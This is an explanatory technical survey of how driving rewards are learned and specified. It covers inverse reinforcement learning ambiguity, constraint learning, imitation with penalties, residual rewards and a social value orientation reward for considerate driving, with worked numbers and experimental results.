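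Knowing every action's reward in only some of the states can also determine the rest. In the two-state world, knowing both rewards in A is enough, because the reward for staying determines V(A), and the reward for going then determines V(B). A designer who is sure that distant cars don't affect each other knows the social part of the reward for every action in states where the cars are far apart. Whether this determines the rest depends on the transitions.

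Anchors can also fail for lack of data. If demonstrators rarely take the anchor action, its estimated probability is unreliable, and taking the logarithm magnifies small errors in it. Geng and colleagues' bound on the reward error multiplies errors in the log-probabilities by 2/(1 − γ), which is 20 when γ is 0.9. Fixing an average reward can avoid this problem. In medicine, for example, a designer might measure the average outcome of standard care from historical records and use it to set the normalization instead of guessing.

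### Priors

A designer who isn't sure of any reward may prefer to express a belief about all of them. Bayesian IRL starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible reward before seeing any recordings, and then updates it. For two rewards r₁ and r₂, Bayes' rule gives

p(r₁|data) / p(r₂|data) = [p(data|r₁) / p(data|r₂)] × [p(r₁) / p(r₂)].

If the rewards differ only by shaping, the data are equally probable under both, and the first ratio on the right is 1. If the designer thought r₁ was three times as likely as r₂ at the start, r₁ is still three times as likely after a million recordings. The prior alone therefore determines which reward is selected from the set.

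In the two-state world, a bell-shaped prior centred on zero, equally wide for all four rewards, favours the candidate with the smallest sum of squares. With plenty of data, the selected rewards are −0.65 for staying in A, 0.17 for leaving A, 0.79 for staying in B and −0.31 for leaving B. If the designer instead centres the prior on a reward of 1 for every step that starts in B, these become −0.35, 0.07, 1.49 and 0.79. The reward for leaving B changes from negative to positive, although the behaviour is the same. Koev's quadratic penalty is a prior of this type.

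Some methods contain a prior that their users may not notice. Rawat and Rust report that the early approach of choosing the reward with the widest margin is equivalent to assuming a prior in which most rewards are close to zero. An explicit prior lets a designer inspect the whole range of rewards that remain probable and see where more data have failed to narrow it.

### More environments and more demonstrators

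All these specifications add assumptions. Recording the same preferences in a second environment adds information. Each environment has its own V, but the reward is the same, so the two expressions for it must agree:

log π₁ + V₁ − γ₁ · E₁[V₁(s′)] = log π₂ + V₂ − γ₂ · E₂[V₂(s′)]

There is one such equation for every state-action pair and two unknowns for every state. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the exact condition for solving them. The equations must determine every combination of the unknowns except one, which corresponds to adding the same constant to every reward. Equivalently, any change to the reward that counts as shaping in both environments must be a constant. With three demonstrators, the same condition applies to three sets of unknowns.

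A difference in patience between demonstrators can be enough, even if the transitions are identical. In that case, the actions must differ enough in where they lead that, for every non-constant function of the next state, the agent can change the function's expected value in at least one state by choosing a different action. Rolland and colleagues observe that the same condition lets a single demonstrator's behaviour determine a reward that depends only on the state, if such a reward exists.

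The two-state world meets this condition. Suppose a second, more patient agent has the same reward as the first but a discount factor of 0.9. If staying is worth 0 in both states, the maximum-entropy model predicts that the second agent will stay in A 47 per cent of the time and in B 60 per cent of the time. If staying in A is worth 1, the figures are 68 and 39 per cent. Recordings of the second agent would therefore reveal the wrong anchor, which recordings of the first could not.

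This approach has three limits. First, it assumes that both demonstrators have the same reward, which is doubtful for drivers in different towns. Second, the designer usually has to estimate the transitions, and Rolland and colleagues warn that tiny errors can make the equations look solvable when they aren't. Third, if part of the state changes independently of everything else in every environment, as the weather does, no number of demonstrators can determine the reward. A driver may love sunshine but can't bring it about, so the driver's choices don't reveal the preference. Nor do they reveal the driver's concern for another car if nothing at the junction affects how that car moves.

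Designers can also combine features with extra demonstrators. Rolland and colleagues extend their condition to rewards that are linear in features and find that it is easier to meet with fewer features. They also show that under a weaker condition, a reward that fits two environments leads to the best policy in a third, even though the reward remains ambiguous.

Demonstrators in the same environment can also help narrow down the reward if they make different mistakes. Kim and colleagues intersect the sets of rewards compatible with each imperfect demonstrator, and they give a condition under which adding a demonstrator is certain to shrink the intersection. The new demonstrator must spend some share of its time on state-action pairs that no earlier demonstrator has tried, and the declared limit on how far it falls short of optimal must be less than that share divided by the number of pairs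 already covered. If the earlier recordings cover 20 pairs and the new demonstrator spends a tenth of its time on other pairs, the limit must be below 0.005, with rewards scaled to add up to 1 across the environment. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. Designers specify the limits by hand, and a limit that is too strict can exclude the true reward.

### Choosing without knowing the reward

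Skalse and colleagues describe a common habit of adding assumptions until only one reward remains. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose keeping every reward that fits and choosing the action plan, or whatever else the designer needs, that does least badly in the worst case. If R is the set of candidate rewards and L(r,x) is the loss from choosing x when the true reward is r, the designer chooses the x that achieves

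min over x of [ max over r in R of L(r,x) ].

Lazzati and Metelli object to the usual practice, in which an algorithm picks an arbitrary reward from the set, treats it as the true one and gives no estimate of the possible loss. The value of the expression above estimates that loss, and they call it the uninformativeness of the data for that use. It is also more useful than asking only whether the ambiguity is harmless, because some ambiguity that isn't quite harmless may cause very little loss.

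This approach lets a designer specify a range instead of a number. Suppose the designer of the two-state world knows that staying in B is worth 0, but can say only that staying in A is worth between 0 and 1. Then going from A to B is worth between 2.26 and 4.26. Consider an agent that starts in A with γ = 0.9. If staying in A is worth 0, remaining there forever loses 2.26 compared with the best plan. If staying in A is worth 1, going to B for good loses 5.74. Of these two plans, remaining in A is the robust choice because it loses at most 2.26. A designer who had set the value of staying in A to 0 would have sent the agent to B without learning that this could lose 5.74.

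Lazzati and Metelli also find that when the designer needs a reward as the output, the most robust one may not fit the data, just as the centre of a crescent can lie outside it.

The worst case has to be finite, though, and shaping terms can be arbitrarily large. Lazzati and Metelli restrict every reward to lie between 0 and 1, so their method also depends on a specification, though a weak one. If the guaranteed loss is still too high to accept, they recommend collecting more data or settling for a weaker guarantee. The calculation can also be hard. Rob-ReL, the algorithm they analyse in detail, handles only one kind of use, judging how much better one policy is than another.

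## How are hand-specified and learned parts combined in one reward?

Most systems that combine hand-written and learned rewards add them together, but they differ in which part the designer writes. For a self-driving car, the designer might specify the destination and let an algorithm learn what drivers avoid on the way, or write penalties for crashing and let the algorithm learn the rest from recordings of human drivers. If the designer divides the reward poorly, one part ends up including something that belongs in the other, and the mistake may not show until the car drives somewhere new.

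### A known task and a learned constraint

Inverse constraint learning starts with a task reward that the designer already knows and infers the constraints that the demonstrators follow. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of merging onto a highway, where the safe gap between cars is hard to write as a formula because it depends on speed, traffic and weather.

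A constraint consists of a cost c(s,a), which is never negative, and a limit on the total cost. The agent maximises the task reward r₀ while keeping its expected cost within the limit. A limit of zero gives a hard constraint, which the agent may never break, and a higher limit gives a soft one. With a suitable price η for each unit of cost, the agent behaves as if its reward were

r(s,a) = r₀(s,a) − η · c(s,a).

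The constraint is therefore a residual reward with a minus sign.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the usual algorithm with an agent that has to cross a grid. The agent first plans the shortest path, straight to the goal. The demonstrators took a detour, so the algorithm marks as forbidden an area on the agent's path that they never visited. The agent plans a new path around this area, and the two steps repeat until its path matches the demonstrations.

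Even when the task term is known, the learned residual is determined only up to potential shaping. Requiring the residual to be a non-negative cost doesn't remove this ambiguity in a task that never ends, because subtracting a large enough constant makes any residual reward negative, and subtracting a constant is itself a form of shaping. A hard constraint removes more of the ambiguity, since no finite shaping term can make an action impossible.

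Liu and colleagues explain that most methods treat the task reward as known because many pairs of rewards and constraints would otherwise explain the same demonstrations. The inferred constraints then depend heavily on that reward. If the designer assumes that drivers want the shortest route when they prefer a scenic one, the algorithm may infer that the short road is closed.

Even with the right task reward, a constraint learned from one car may not suit another. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) argues that constraint-learning methods recover both the states in which something has gone wrong and the states from which failure is unavoidable, since careful demonstrators avoid both. For example, a car that travels at 20 metres per second and brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop, so a careful driver is never 20 metres from a wall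 at that speed. A car that brakes half as hard needs 50 metres, and would hit the wall if it relied on a constraint learned from the first car. The paper suggests recording demonstrators under different dynamics, learning a constraint for each, and forbidding only the states that all the constraints forbid.

### Transferable constraint learning

Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, wanted constraints that a robot could reuse for new tasks, without requiring the designer to know the original task reward. Their method, transferable constraint learning, asks only for the features that a task reward may use. It then divides the total reward into a task part and a residual:

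1. Maximum-entropy IRL fits a total reward r and a policy π to the demonstrations.
2. Among the task rewards that the designer's features can express, the algorithm looks for the one whose policy is closest to π. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two policies choose every action with the same probability and grows as they differ.
3. The algorithm subtracts this task reward from the total and treats the remainder as the constraint.

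The method aims to explain as much of the behaviour as possible by the task and leave only the rest to the constraint. The limit for each step is the highest cost of any demonstrated step, so everything the demonstrators did remains allowed. For a new task, the designer writes a new task reward and the robot maximises it subject to the old constraint.

In the main test, a simulated tray had to carry an object to a goal without letting it tilt more than 15 degrees. The task part could use only the positions of the tray and the goal. Jang and colleagues trained a policy with a hand-written constraint and collected 32 demonstrations of it carrying a bar-shaped object. They then tested the learned constraint in 6,000 environments with three types of object. Half of the environments had starting points and goals like those in the demonstrations, and the other half had random ones.

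The method succeeded in up to 89.1 per cent of trials, bringing the tray and object to the goal with the object still upright. On the two new objects, Jang and colleagues report a success rate up to 72 per cent higher than that of the next best method, ICRL, a neural network that learns a constraint from a known task reward. ICRL and two other baselines did about equally well with familiar starting points and goals, but their success rates dropped sharply with new objects. Jang and colleagues suggest that the baselines' constraints still contained parts of the original task.

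They checked this explanation in 100 simpler environments where they knew both parts of the reward. The constraint their method learned had almost no correlation with the true task reward, while the baselines' constraints were highly correlated with it. The designer had given most of the baselines a task reward, so supplying one evidently didn't ensure that the learned constraint would be separate from it.

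The division between task and constraint depends on the task features, which Jang and colleagues chose by hand. Because neither feature describes how far the object tilts, the task part can't reward keeping it upright, and that preference ends up in the constraint. If they had included tilt as a task feature, the algorithm could have treated balance as part of the task, leaving little of it in the constraint. If they had left out the goal's position, the attraction to the old goal would have ended up in the constraint, and the robot would have carried it into every new task. The constraint also contains any shaping in the total reward that the task features can't express.

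### One constraint for demonstrators with different goals

A single group of demonstrators provides weak evidence about constraints. If none of them drives down a certain street, it may be closed or may lead somewhere they don't want to go. The evidence is stronger if drivers with different destinations all avoid the street, even when it would save them time.

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) compares several ways to learn a shared constraint from demonstrators with different goals. In one, the designer specifies each demonstrator's own reward, and the algorithm learns only a penalty they all share. In another, the algorithm learns both the individual rewards and the shared penalty. The split between them is then ambiguous, because adding any function to every individual reward and subtracting it from the shared part leaves each demonstrator's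 total reward unchanged. A third approach learns a total reward for each demonstrator and averages them, which isolates the constraint only if the individual goals roughly cancel out.

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) introduces Multi-Objective Constraint Inference (MOCI), which limits this ambiguity by giving the two parts different forms. Each group's reward is a weighted sum of features, while the shared part is a list of forbidden states. The algorithm sorts demonstrations into groups by expectation-maximisation, fits the weights for each group and then searches for constraints among the states that appear in no demonstration.

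Forbidding a state removes every route through it, so the model assigns more probability to the remaining routes. Suppose three routes are equally good and the recorded drivers use only two. Forbidding the third raises the probability of each recorded route from 1/3 to 1/2, which increases the average log-likelihood by log 1.5, or about 0.41. MOCI adds a constraint only if this gain exceeds a threshold that the designer sets. If the unused route were much worse than the others and the model gave it a probability of 1 per cent, the gain would be only about 0.01.

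Shah and colleagues tested MOCI on small grids with water that no one could cross. The data contained ten unlabeled trajectories from each of two simulated experts, one that preferred grass and one that preferred rocks. On a five-by-five grid, MOCI recovered the constraints with a mean squared error of 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods that assume a single kind of demonstrator. If a method labels every cell either forbidden or allowed, an error of 0.027 means less than one wrong cell out of 25, and 0.25 about six.

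However, separating the experts seems to explain little of this improvement. In a further test over 50 sets of demonstrations, Shah and colleagues made MOCI treat all the trajectories as coming from one group, and its average error was 0.0267, compared with 0.0233 for two groups. Both figures varied by more than 0.03 between sets. Even with one group, MOCI learns the weights instead of taking the reward as given, which may explain more of the improvement.

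MOCI also forbade some ordinary cells that neither expert had happened to visit. Because the threshold applies to the average gain per trajectory, it doesn't become stricter when there are few demonstrations. In the example with three equally good routes, the chance that every driver misses an open third route is 44 per cent with two drivers and less than one in a thousand with 20, but the gain from forbidding it would be 0.41 in either case. Shah and colleagues found more false constraints when data were scarce, and slightly more on larger grids with the same 20 trajectories.

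The designer must also specify the number of groups in advance, and every constraint must be absolute. MOCI therefore cannot represent a speed limit that drivers usually respect but sometimes break.

### Imitation with hand-written penalties

In other designs, the car learns most of its driving skill from demonstrations, and the designer specifies only what it must avoid. *InfoGAIL* (2017) adds a penalty for hitting other cars or leaving the road, because a learner that only imitates can't do better than its demonstrators. With the penalty, the simulated car drove considerably further on average.

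Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues (2019), in *Simulating Emergent Properties of Human Driving Behavior*, combined a learned reward with hand-written penalties for highway driving. The learned part was the score from a critic, a network trained to score demonstrated driving high and the learner's driving low. The hand-written part was a penalty of R for hitting another vehicle or going more than 10 centimetres off the road, and R/2 for braking harder than 3 metres per second squared. If several penalties applied at once, only the largest counted.

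Bhattacharyya and colleagues trained a policy on 15 minutes of traffic from a Californian highway, then used it to drive 100 cars at once. Adding the penalties to imitation reduced collisions, off-road driving and hard braking. It also brought lane changes and the gaps between cars closer to those of human drivers, although none of the penalties was based on either.

The penalties can conflict with the demonstrations. Bhattacharyya and colleagues show that, under idealised conditions, the learner can still match the demonstrators exactly if they never do anything forbidden, but it can't reproduce forbidden behaviour. Human drivers sometimes brake hard for good reason, so the relative sizes of the penalties matter. If the penalty is R for a collision and R/2 for hard braking, an emergency stop is still better than a crash.

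This design produces a policy but not necessarily a reusable reward. In the idealised analysis, the critic's score depends on how much more often the demonstrators take an action than the learner does, so the score is zero everywhere once the learner matches the demonstrators.

Researchers at Waymo, which develops self-driving cars, used a simpler combination on a much larger scale. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, trained on more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. Their objective was

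expected return from the hand-written reward + β · average log π(a|s) over the demonstrations,

where β sets the weight of imitation. The hand-written reward has two parts. If the nearest vehicle is d metres away, the collision part is d − 1 when d is below 1 and zero otherwise, so a gap of 40 centimetres gives −0.6. The off-road part starts 1 metre inside the edge of the road and falls to −2 at 1 metre outside it. Where demonstrations are plentiful, both terms guide the car, and in unfamiliar situations it relies mostly on the reward.

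The table shows results for policies trained on the hardest tenth of the scenarios. A failure means colliding or leaving the road, and route progress is the distance covered compared with the human driver's.

| Training | Failures, hardest 1% of scenarios | Failures, all scenarios | Route progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying recorded actions | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98.1% |
| Adversarial imitation in simulation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 96.6% |
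| Hand-written reward only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71.1% |
| Imitation and hand-written reward | 2.59% | 2.81% | 87.6% |

On the hardest scenarios, the combination had 38 per cent fewer failures than the better of the two imitation methods. Across all scenarios, it had no advantage over that method and covered less of the route. The hand-written reward doesn't include a term for progress, so a car can avoid penalties by holding back. When Lu and colleagues added a small reward for progress, the car went considerably further without becoming much less safe, but a large reward made performance worse.

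Lu and colleagues also examined 40 failures of the combined method and 40 of adversarial imitation. The combined method had fewer minor side collisions (8 against 16) and fewer departures from the road (2 against 8). But 7 of its failures came from moving into the wrong lane or merging badly, against none for adversarial imitation. The reward contains no rule about lanes, so the car had to learn lane discipline from imitation alone. In another 15 failures, other cars hit it, against 6 for adversarial imitation. The simulator replayed the other cars' recorded movements, so they couldn't react when the learner did something different.

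Designers disagree about how large the penalties should be. *IGDrivSim* (2024) subtracts 1 at every step for a collision and 1 for being off the road. *Physics-informed Imitative Reinforcement Learning for Real-world Driving* (2024) subtracts 10 for a collision and 2 for leaving the road, because collisions are more serious. It also adds 1 for staying within 20 centimetres of the recorded path, so a collision cancels ten steps of close imitation. Designers can't determine these numbers from recordings without crashes, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the balance between imitation and reward heuristically.

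### Learning a residual from corrections

A designer may already have a policy that works but doesn't drive as people want. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *MEReQ*, let a person watch such a policy and take over when it does something they dislike. Their method learns a residual reward for what the person wants beyond what the policy already does:

r_person = r_policy + w · φ.

As long as the environment stays the same, the algorithm can replace r_policy with the policy's log π, which is a shaped version of that reward. It then fits w by matching feature totals to those of the segments when the person was in control. It can also count most of the driving before each takeover as acceptable, since the person let it continue.

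In a simulated highway example, the original policy's reward was −0.5 for a collision plus a speed term that rose from 0 at 20 metres per second to 0.4 at 30. The desired reward added 0.5 for the right-hand lane and 0.25 for the middle lane. Under this reward, driving at 30 metres per second in the left lane earns 0.4, less than the 0.5 for driving at 20 in the right lane. Driving at 30 in the middle lane earns 0.65, so the car should still move over to pass slow traffic.

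Chen and colleagues then asked a person to supervise the car and keep it in the right-hand lane where possible. The person drove for an average of 654 steps before they were in control less than 5 per cent of the time. Learning the whole reward instead took 1,270 steps when training began from the existing policy and 2,482 when it began from a random one. For a robot arm pushing a wine bottle, the corresponding figures were 423, 564 and 879. Each average comes from only three trials.

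The designer still has to provide features that cover the person's objections. If lane choice were the only feature, the algorithm would have to treat a takeover for following too closely as a preference about lanes. The method also requires a simulator. Chen and colleagues warn that training can become unstable when the interventions vary a lot.

A person can also correct a reward by comparing behaviours instead of taking control. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, start with a rough reward for the whole task, which can come from a designer, a language model or earlier IRL. They keep this reward fixed and add a correction, which a neural network learns from judgements about which of two short stretches of behaviour is better. On a task in which a robot arm presses a button, adding a correction to a reward learned from demonstrations led to success 100 per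 cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent when that reward was adjusted directly.

Comparisons can correct mistakes in the hand-written part that demonstrations would not reveal. In one test, Cao and colleagues reversed the sign of the rough reward so it favoured moving away from the target, and the robot still learned to succeed every time. The network receives the rough reward as an input, so it can learn that lower values are better.

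This depends on the judgements being accurate. In most of the experiments, a program made them using the true reward. When 10 per cent of the judgements were wrong, the robot with a hand-written starting reward still pressed the button 98.8 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for a standard method without one. With 15 per cent wrong, the figures fell to 46 and 2.3 per cent. Cao and colleagues also had five volunteers make 400 comparisons, and the starting reward again helped the robot learn faster.

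The hand-written reward and the learned correction have to be of similar size. Cao and colleagues limit the correction to between −1 and 1, so at the junction it couldn't cancel a misplaced arrival bonus of 10 in a single step. They therefore scale down hand-written rewards that vary too much. A hand-written reward much smaller than the correction would have little influence.

As with a known task term, splitting the reward into the designer's reward and a learned correction does not by itself rule out any reward function. The assumptions come from limits on the correction. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), for example, discourages changes to the designer's reward except where it is too generous and conflicts with people's judgements. This should require less feedback when the designer's mistakes are few and simple.

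### What the designer supplies

| Design | The designer supplies | The algorithm learns |
|---|---|---|
| Known task, learned constraint | The full task reward and a limit on the cost | What the demonstrators avoid |
| Transferable constraint learning | Features for the task part, and a new reward for each new task | The total reward and its division into task and constraint |
| Shared constraint, different goals (MOCI) | Features, the number of groups and a threshold for accepting constraints | Each group's weights and the shared forbidden states |
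| Imitation with penalties | What to penalise, how much, and the weight of imitation | All other driving behaviour |
| Residual from takeovers | A working policy, features, a simulator and a person to supervise | How the person's preferences differ from the policy's |
| Residual from comparisons | A rough reward of suitable size and someone to judge behaviour | Corrections to the rough reward |

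## What must a designer know to define a social signal?

A reward for considerate driving is harder to define than a penalty for crashing, because people are less likely to agree on what it should encourage. Before choosing any numbers, the designer has to decide whether a considerate car is one whose neighbours do well, one that makes way for them, or one that leaves them free to act. Koev starts with an idea in social psychology that describes a person's concern for others as an angle.

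### Social value orientation

Social value orientation (SVO) is the weight a person gives to other people's outcomes compared with their own. Psychologists developed the idea through experimental games in which people divide money or points, and the references in Encyclopedia.pub's entry on it go back to 1968. *RACE-SM* (2024), which designs a reward for merging onto a motorway, credits Griesinger and colleagues with the ring model that most driving research uses. The model plots each possible division as a point, with the person's own payoff on the horizontal axis and the other person's on the vertical axis. A person with the angle φ prefers the division with the highest value of

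cos φ · (own payoff) + sin φ · (other's payoff).

At 0° only the person's own payoff counts, at 45° both count equally, and at 90° only the other's counts. At −45° the person wants to be as far ahead of the other as possible.

UBC Sauder's *Ring Measure of Social Values* describes a test of 24 choices, each between two ways to divide money between the chooser and another person. In one, option A gives the chooser $14.50 and costs the other person $3.90, while option B gives the chooser $13.00 and costs the other person $7.00. Option B is worse for both people, but only a competitive person would pick it, because it puts the chooser $20.00 ahead of the other person instead of $18.40.

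Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011), in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, introduced a test with finer gradations. In one item, a person keeps any amount x between 50 and 100, and the other person receives 150 − x. The angle comes from the average amounts over six such items:

SVO = arctan[(average for other − 50) / (average for self − 50)].

Murphy and colleagues gave this test and two older ones to 56 people. On average, the tests classed about 59 per cent of participants as prosocial, 35 per cent as individualistic and very few as competitive. The angles were stable, with a correlation of 0.915 between results a week apart, but they only modestly predicted cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, with a correlation of 0.24.

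A weighted sum can't express a preference for equality. A person at 45° is indifferent between a 100/50 split and a 75/75 split, because both add up to 150. Murphy and colleagues needed nine extra items to distinguish people who want the largest total from people who want equal shares. A driving reward with the same form therefore can't express a preference for sharing a delay fairly among several cars.

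In *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019) applied the formula to driving by replacing the payoffs with the rewards of two cars. They learned these rewards from recordings of US Highway 101 and estimated each driver's angle by finding the angle whose predicted path best matched the real path. On 92 merges, compared with a model without interaction, the squared prediction error was 5 per cent lower for a model in which drivers react to each other but care only about themselves, and 25 per cent lower for a model with the estimated angles.

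A driver's angle seems much less stable than that of a person dividing money. In one merge, the estimated angle of a driver blocking the merging car was egoistic at first, rose when the driver dropped back to open a gap, and fell again after the other car had merged. Schwarting and colleagues also note that they can estimate an angle only while cars are strongly affecting each other. In a simulated merge with a driver set to 80°, the estimate was inaccurate before the interaction, converged to 80° during it and drifted away afterwards.

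### Three meanings of "social"

In Schwarting and colleagues' model, the social part of the reward is the reward the other driver receives. *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* (2022) instead uses a pedestrian's utility, so that the car yields to people on foot.

A designer who uses welfare has to know what other road users want. Schwarting and colleagues learned this from data, but a car on the road can't observe what a particular neighbour is trying to do. *Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles with Interaction-Aware Behavioral Prediction and Social-Attention Neural Network* (2023) deals with this by assuming that a cooperative driver who doesn't know the others' intentions will help them with every objective in the model.

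Koev objects that a car that just stays out of the way gets a high social reward under this definition, because its neighbours complete their journeys without it. Koev proposes measuring how the car's actions affect its neighbours instead, so that a car that affects nobody gets a social reward of about zero. This requires the designer to judge what the neighbours would have done otherwise.

A third option is to measure how much a car restricts what others can do. Koev puts two existing measures in this category, Feasible Action-Space Reduction (FeAR) and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), and considers them effective for planning and safety checks. But Koev objects that such measures define what a car shouldn't do and don't capture positive intentions, such as letting someone through. The designer also has to know which actions were open to the neighbours.

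The small junction from earlier shows how the definitions differ. The northbound car's welfare is its return, counted as before.

| What the eastbound car does | Other car's welfare | Effect, compared with an empty junction | Options the other car loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives on | 5 | −1 | Moving forward, for one step |
| Waits one step | 6 | 0 | None |
| Is nowhere near | 6 | 0 | None |

All three columns give waiting the same value as being absent. To reward waiting, a designer has to compare it with driving on, which gives it an effect of +1, rather than with an empty junction. Koev's signal rewards waiting, so it counts yielding as a benefit to others and not just as the absence of harm.

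### Distances and context

Designers can avoid some of these questions by measuring something simpler, such as distance. In *Sample Efficient Social Navigation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Baghi and Dudek (2021) trained a simulated robot to move through crowds recorded on a university campus and a pavement. The designer supplies features that describe the risk of colliding with nearby pedestrians, using circles of 0.65 and 1 metre around the robot, and features that point the robot towards its goal. A neural network then learns the reward from these features.

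For comparison, Baghi and Dudek also trained a robot on a hand-written reward. It gives 1 for reaching the goal, a small bonus for progress and −1 for coming within two pedestrian radii (20 centimetres in their simulation) of someone. Between 20 and 40 centimetres, the penalty is milder, and the paper prints it as 0.01 times the distance. Under that formula, a robot at 40 centimetres loses about twice as much as one just over 20 centimetres away, which is presumably the opposite of what a designer would want.

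Baghi and Dudek argue that social rules are hard to write as code and that trying to do so often produces "fragile threshold-dependent behavior". The robot's behaviour can change abruptly at 20 centimetres, although a pedestrian would hardly notice the difference between 19 and 21. If the reward is learned, designers don't have to choose the penalties, but they still have to choose the circles, and a radius that suits a campus may be too large for a crowded station.

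Whether a social rule applies at all can also depend on context. In *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents*, Guo, Wang and colleagues give the example of a household robot that should respect people's privacy when entering a bathroom but doesn't need to when entering the kitchen. Their examples of context for a self-driving car are weather, accidents and road blocks. Developers who write such rewards by hand have to set exact values for obeying and breaking every rule. Guo and colleagues' method learns these values and when each rule applies, but it needs to observe the relevant context.

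### Koev's social impact reward

Koev's social impact reward has a term for yielding and one for disruption. Both apply only inside an influence zone, the region in which the designer counts the car as able to affect others. As the thesis describes it in words, the reward is

r_social = w_y · (1 − v/v_max) · n + w_d · Σ min(Δvᵢ/5, 1),

where the sum covers only neighbours that have lost more than 1 metre per second since the previous step.

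In the yielding term, v is the car's speed, v_max is its maximum speed and n is the number of neighbours nearby. The weight w_y is 0.2, so a stopped car receives 0.2 for each nearby neighbour and a car at full speed receives nothing. In the disruption term, Δvᵢ is the speed neighbour i has lost, and the weight w_d is −1. A neighbour that loses 5 metres per second or more counts as fully disrupted. The car receives a penalty of 5 if it causes a neighbour to crash.

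Suppose the car is driving at half its maximum speed with two neighbours nearby. One neighbour slows by 3 metres per second and the other by 0.5. The yielding term is 0.2 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.2. The second neighbour's slowdown is too small to count, so the disruption term is −3/5 = −0.6. The total is −0.4.

The formula in Koev's thesis raises speed losses below 1 metre per second to 1, although the description says they are ignored. Under the formula, the car is penalised at least 0.2 for each neighbour, even one that doesn't slow down. That would cancel the largest reward the car can get for yielding to that neighbour, and if the penalty and the yielding reward cover the same neighbours, the social reward could never be positive. Koev reports positive average returns for two of the three experts, which suggests that the experiments followed the description.

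The table lists the knowledge behind each part. The last column gives illustrations, not cases that Koev tested.

| Part | Setting | Knowledge it encodes | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yielding | 0.2 per neighbour when stopped | Slowing down here lets others through | A car on a main road earns a reward for stopping, even though the side traffic has to give way |
| Disruption | −1 for a full disruption | A neighbour that slows nearby does so because of the car | In a queue, neighbours slow down for traffic ahead |
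| Dead zone | 1 m/s | How much speeds vary in ordinary traffic | A driver who eases off by 0.9 m/s each second for ten seconds loses 9 m/s without any penalty |
| Cap | 5 m/s | How much braking to blame on the car | An emergency stop counts the same as hard braking |
| Influence zone | The approach lane after the first 8 m, plus the junction; neighbours within 20 m | The layout of the junction and how far cars affect each other | At 30 m/s, a neighbour covers 20 m in 0.7 seconds |

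The speed thresholds also depend on how often the designer compares speeds. Koev's car makes one decision per second. If the designer also compares speeds once per second, a neighbour that brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared loses 1.5 metres per second between comparisons, which counts as disruption. At two comparisons per second, the same braking produces a loss of only 0.75 metres per second, which falls in the dead zone.

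The designer has to know who has right of way to judge whether the formula makes sense, even though right of way doesn't appear in it. In Koev's larger grid, the other cars have priority, so a car that yields to them is only following the rules. If the car had priority instead, the same term would reward it for stopping, which would confuse everyone else.

Koev calls the influence zone a particularly clear example of the burden on designers. To define it, a designer must know the junction's geometry, the priority rules and the distance over which cars interact, "none of which transfer automatically across road topologies". In the grids, the zone consists of the cell where the paths cross and the cell before it. The simulated intersection needs a different definition, in metres and lane segments, and a roundabout or slip road would need another.

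The zone is meant to stop cars from collecting social reward passively. It stops distant cars, but a car can still drive into the zone, stop and earn 0.2 per neighbour at every decision for as long as other cars keep coming. An episode lasts up to 20 seconds, so a car that always has one neighbour nearby could earn almost 4. In fact, Koev's altruistic expert never reached its destination.

### Who counts as a neighbour

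Koev's signal covers only vehicles and leaves out pedestrians, cyclists and wheelchair users, which Koev calls a substantial blind spot. A car that stops to let other cars pass would earn a social reward even if it blocked a pedestrian waiting to cross. An egoistic car may be even less likely to yield its right of way to a cyclist than to another car.

Adding these people to n wouldn't be enough, because the disruption term measures lost speed, which means little for a pedestrian kept waiting at the kerb by the car. Koev suggests separate terms for vehicles and vulnerable road users, with weights that anyone can inspect. The designer would then have to decide how much a pedestrian's delay matters compared with a driver's, and measure each kind of effect differently. For example, passing a cyclist too closely may not slow the cyclist down.

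### Does the signal distinguish the experts?

A social signal is useful for choosing between kinds of driving only if its value differs between them. Koev checked this in the simulated intersection using three expert policies, trained at social angles of 0° (egoistic), 45° (prosocial) and 90° (altruistic). The table shows their average returns per episode.

| Expert | Neighbours' average reward | Social impact reward | Individual reward |
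|---|---|---|---|
| Egoistic | 7.00 | −2.00 | 7.13 |
| Prosocial | 12.16 | 0.68 | 4.88 |
| Altruistic | 12.24 | 1.76 | 0.01 |

Koev rejects welfare, the neighbours' average reward, as the social signal because it is almost the same for the prosocial and altruistic experts. The social impact reward ranks the three experts in the expected order, but it varies so much between episodes that the gaps between them are hard to see. For the prosocial expert, its standard deviation is 6.75, about ten times its average.

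Koev measures the gaps with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by their pooled standard deviation. On the scale used in the thesis, a d below 0.2 is negligible, 0.2 to 0.5 is small, 0.5 to 0.8 is medium, and above 0.8 is large.

| Comparison | Neighbours' average reward | Social impact reward | Individual reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egoistic and prosocial | 1.17 | 0.46 | 0.67 |
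| Prosocial and altruistic | 0.02 | 0.17 | 1.93 |
| Egoistic and altruistic | 1.16 | 0.72 | 2.96 |

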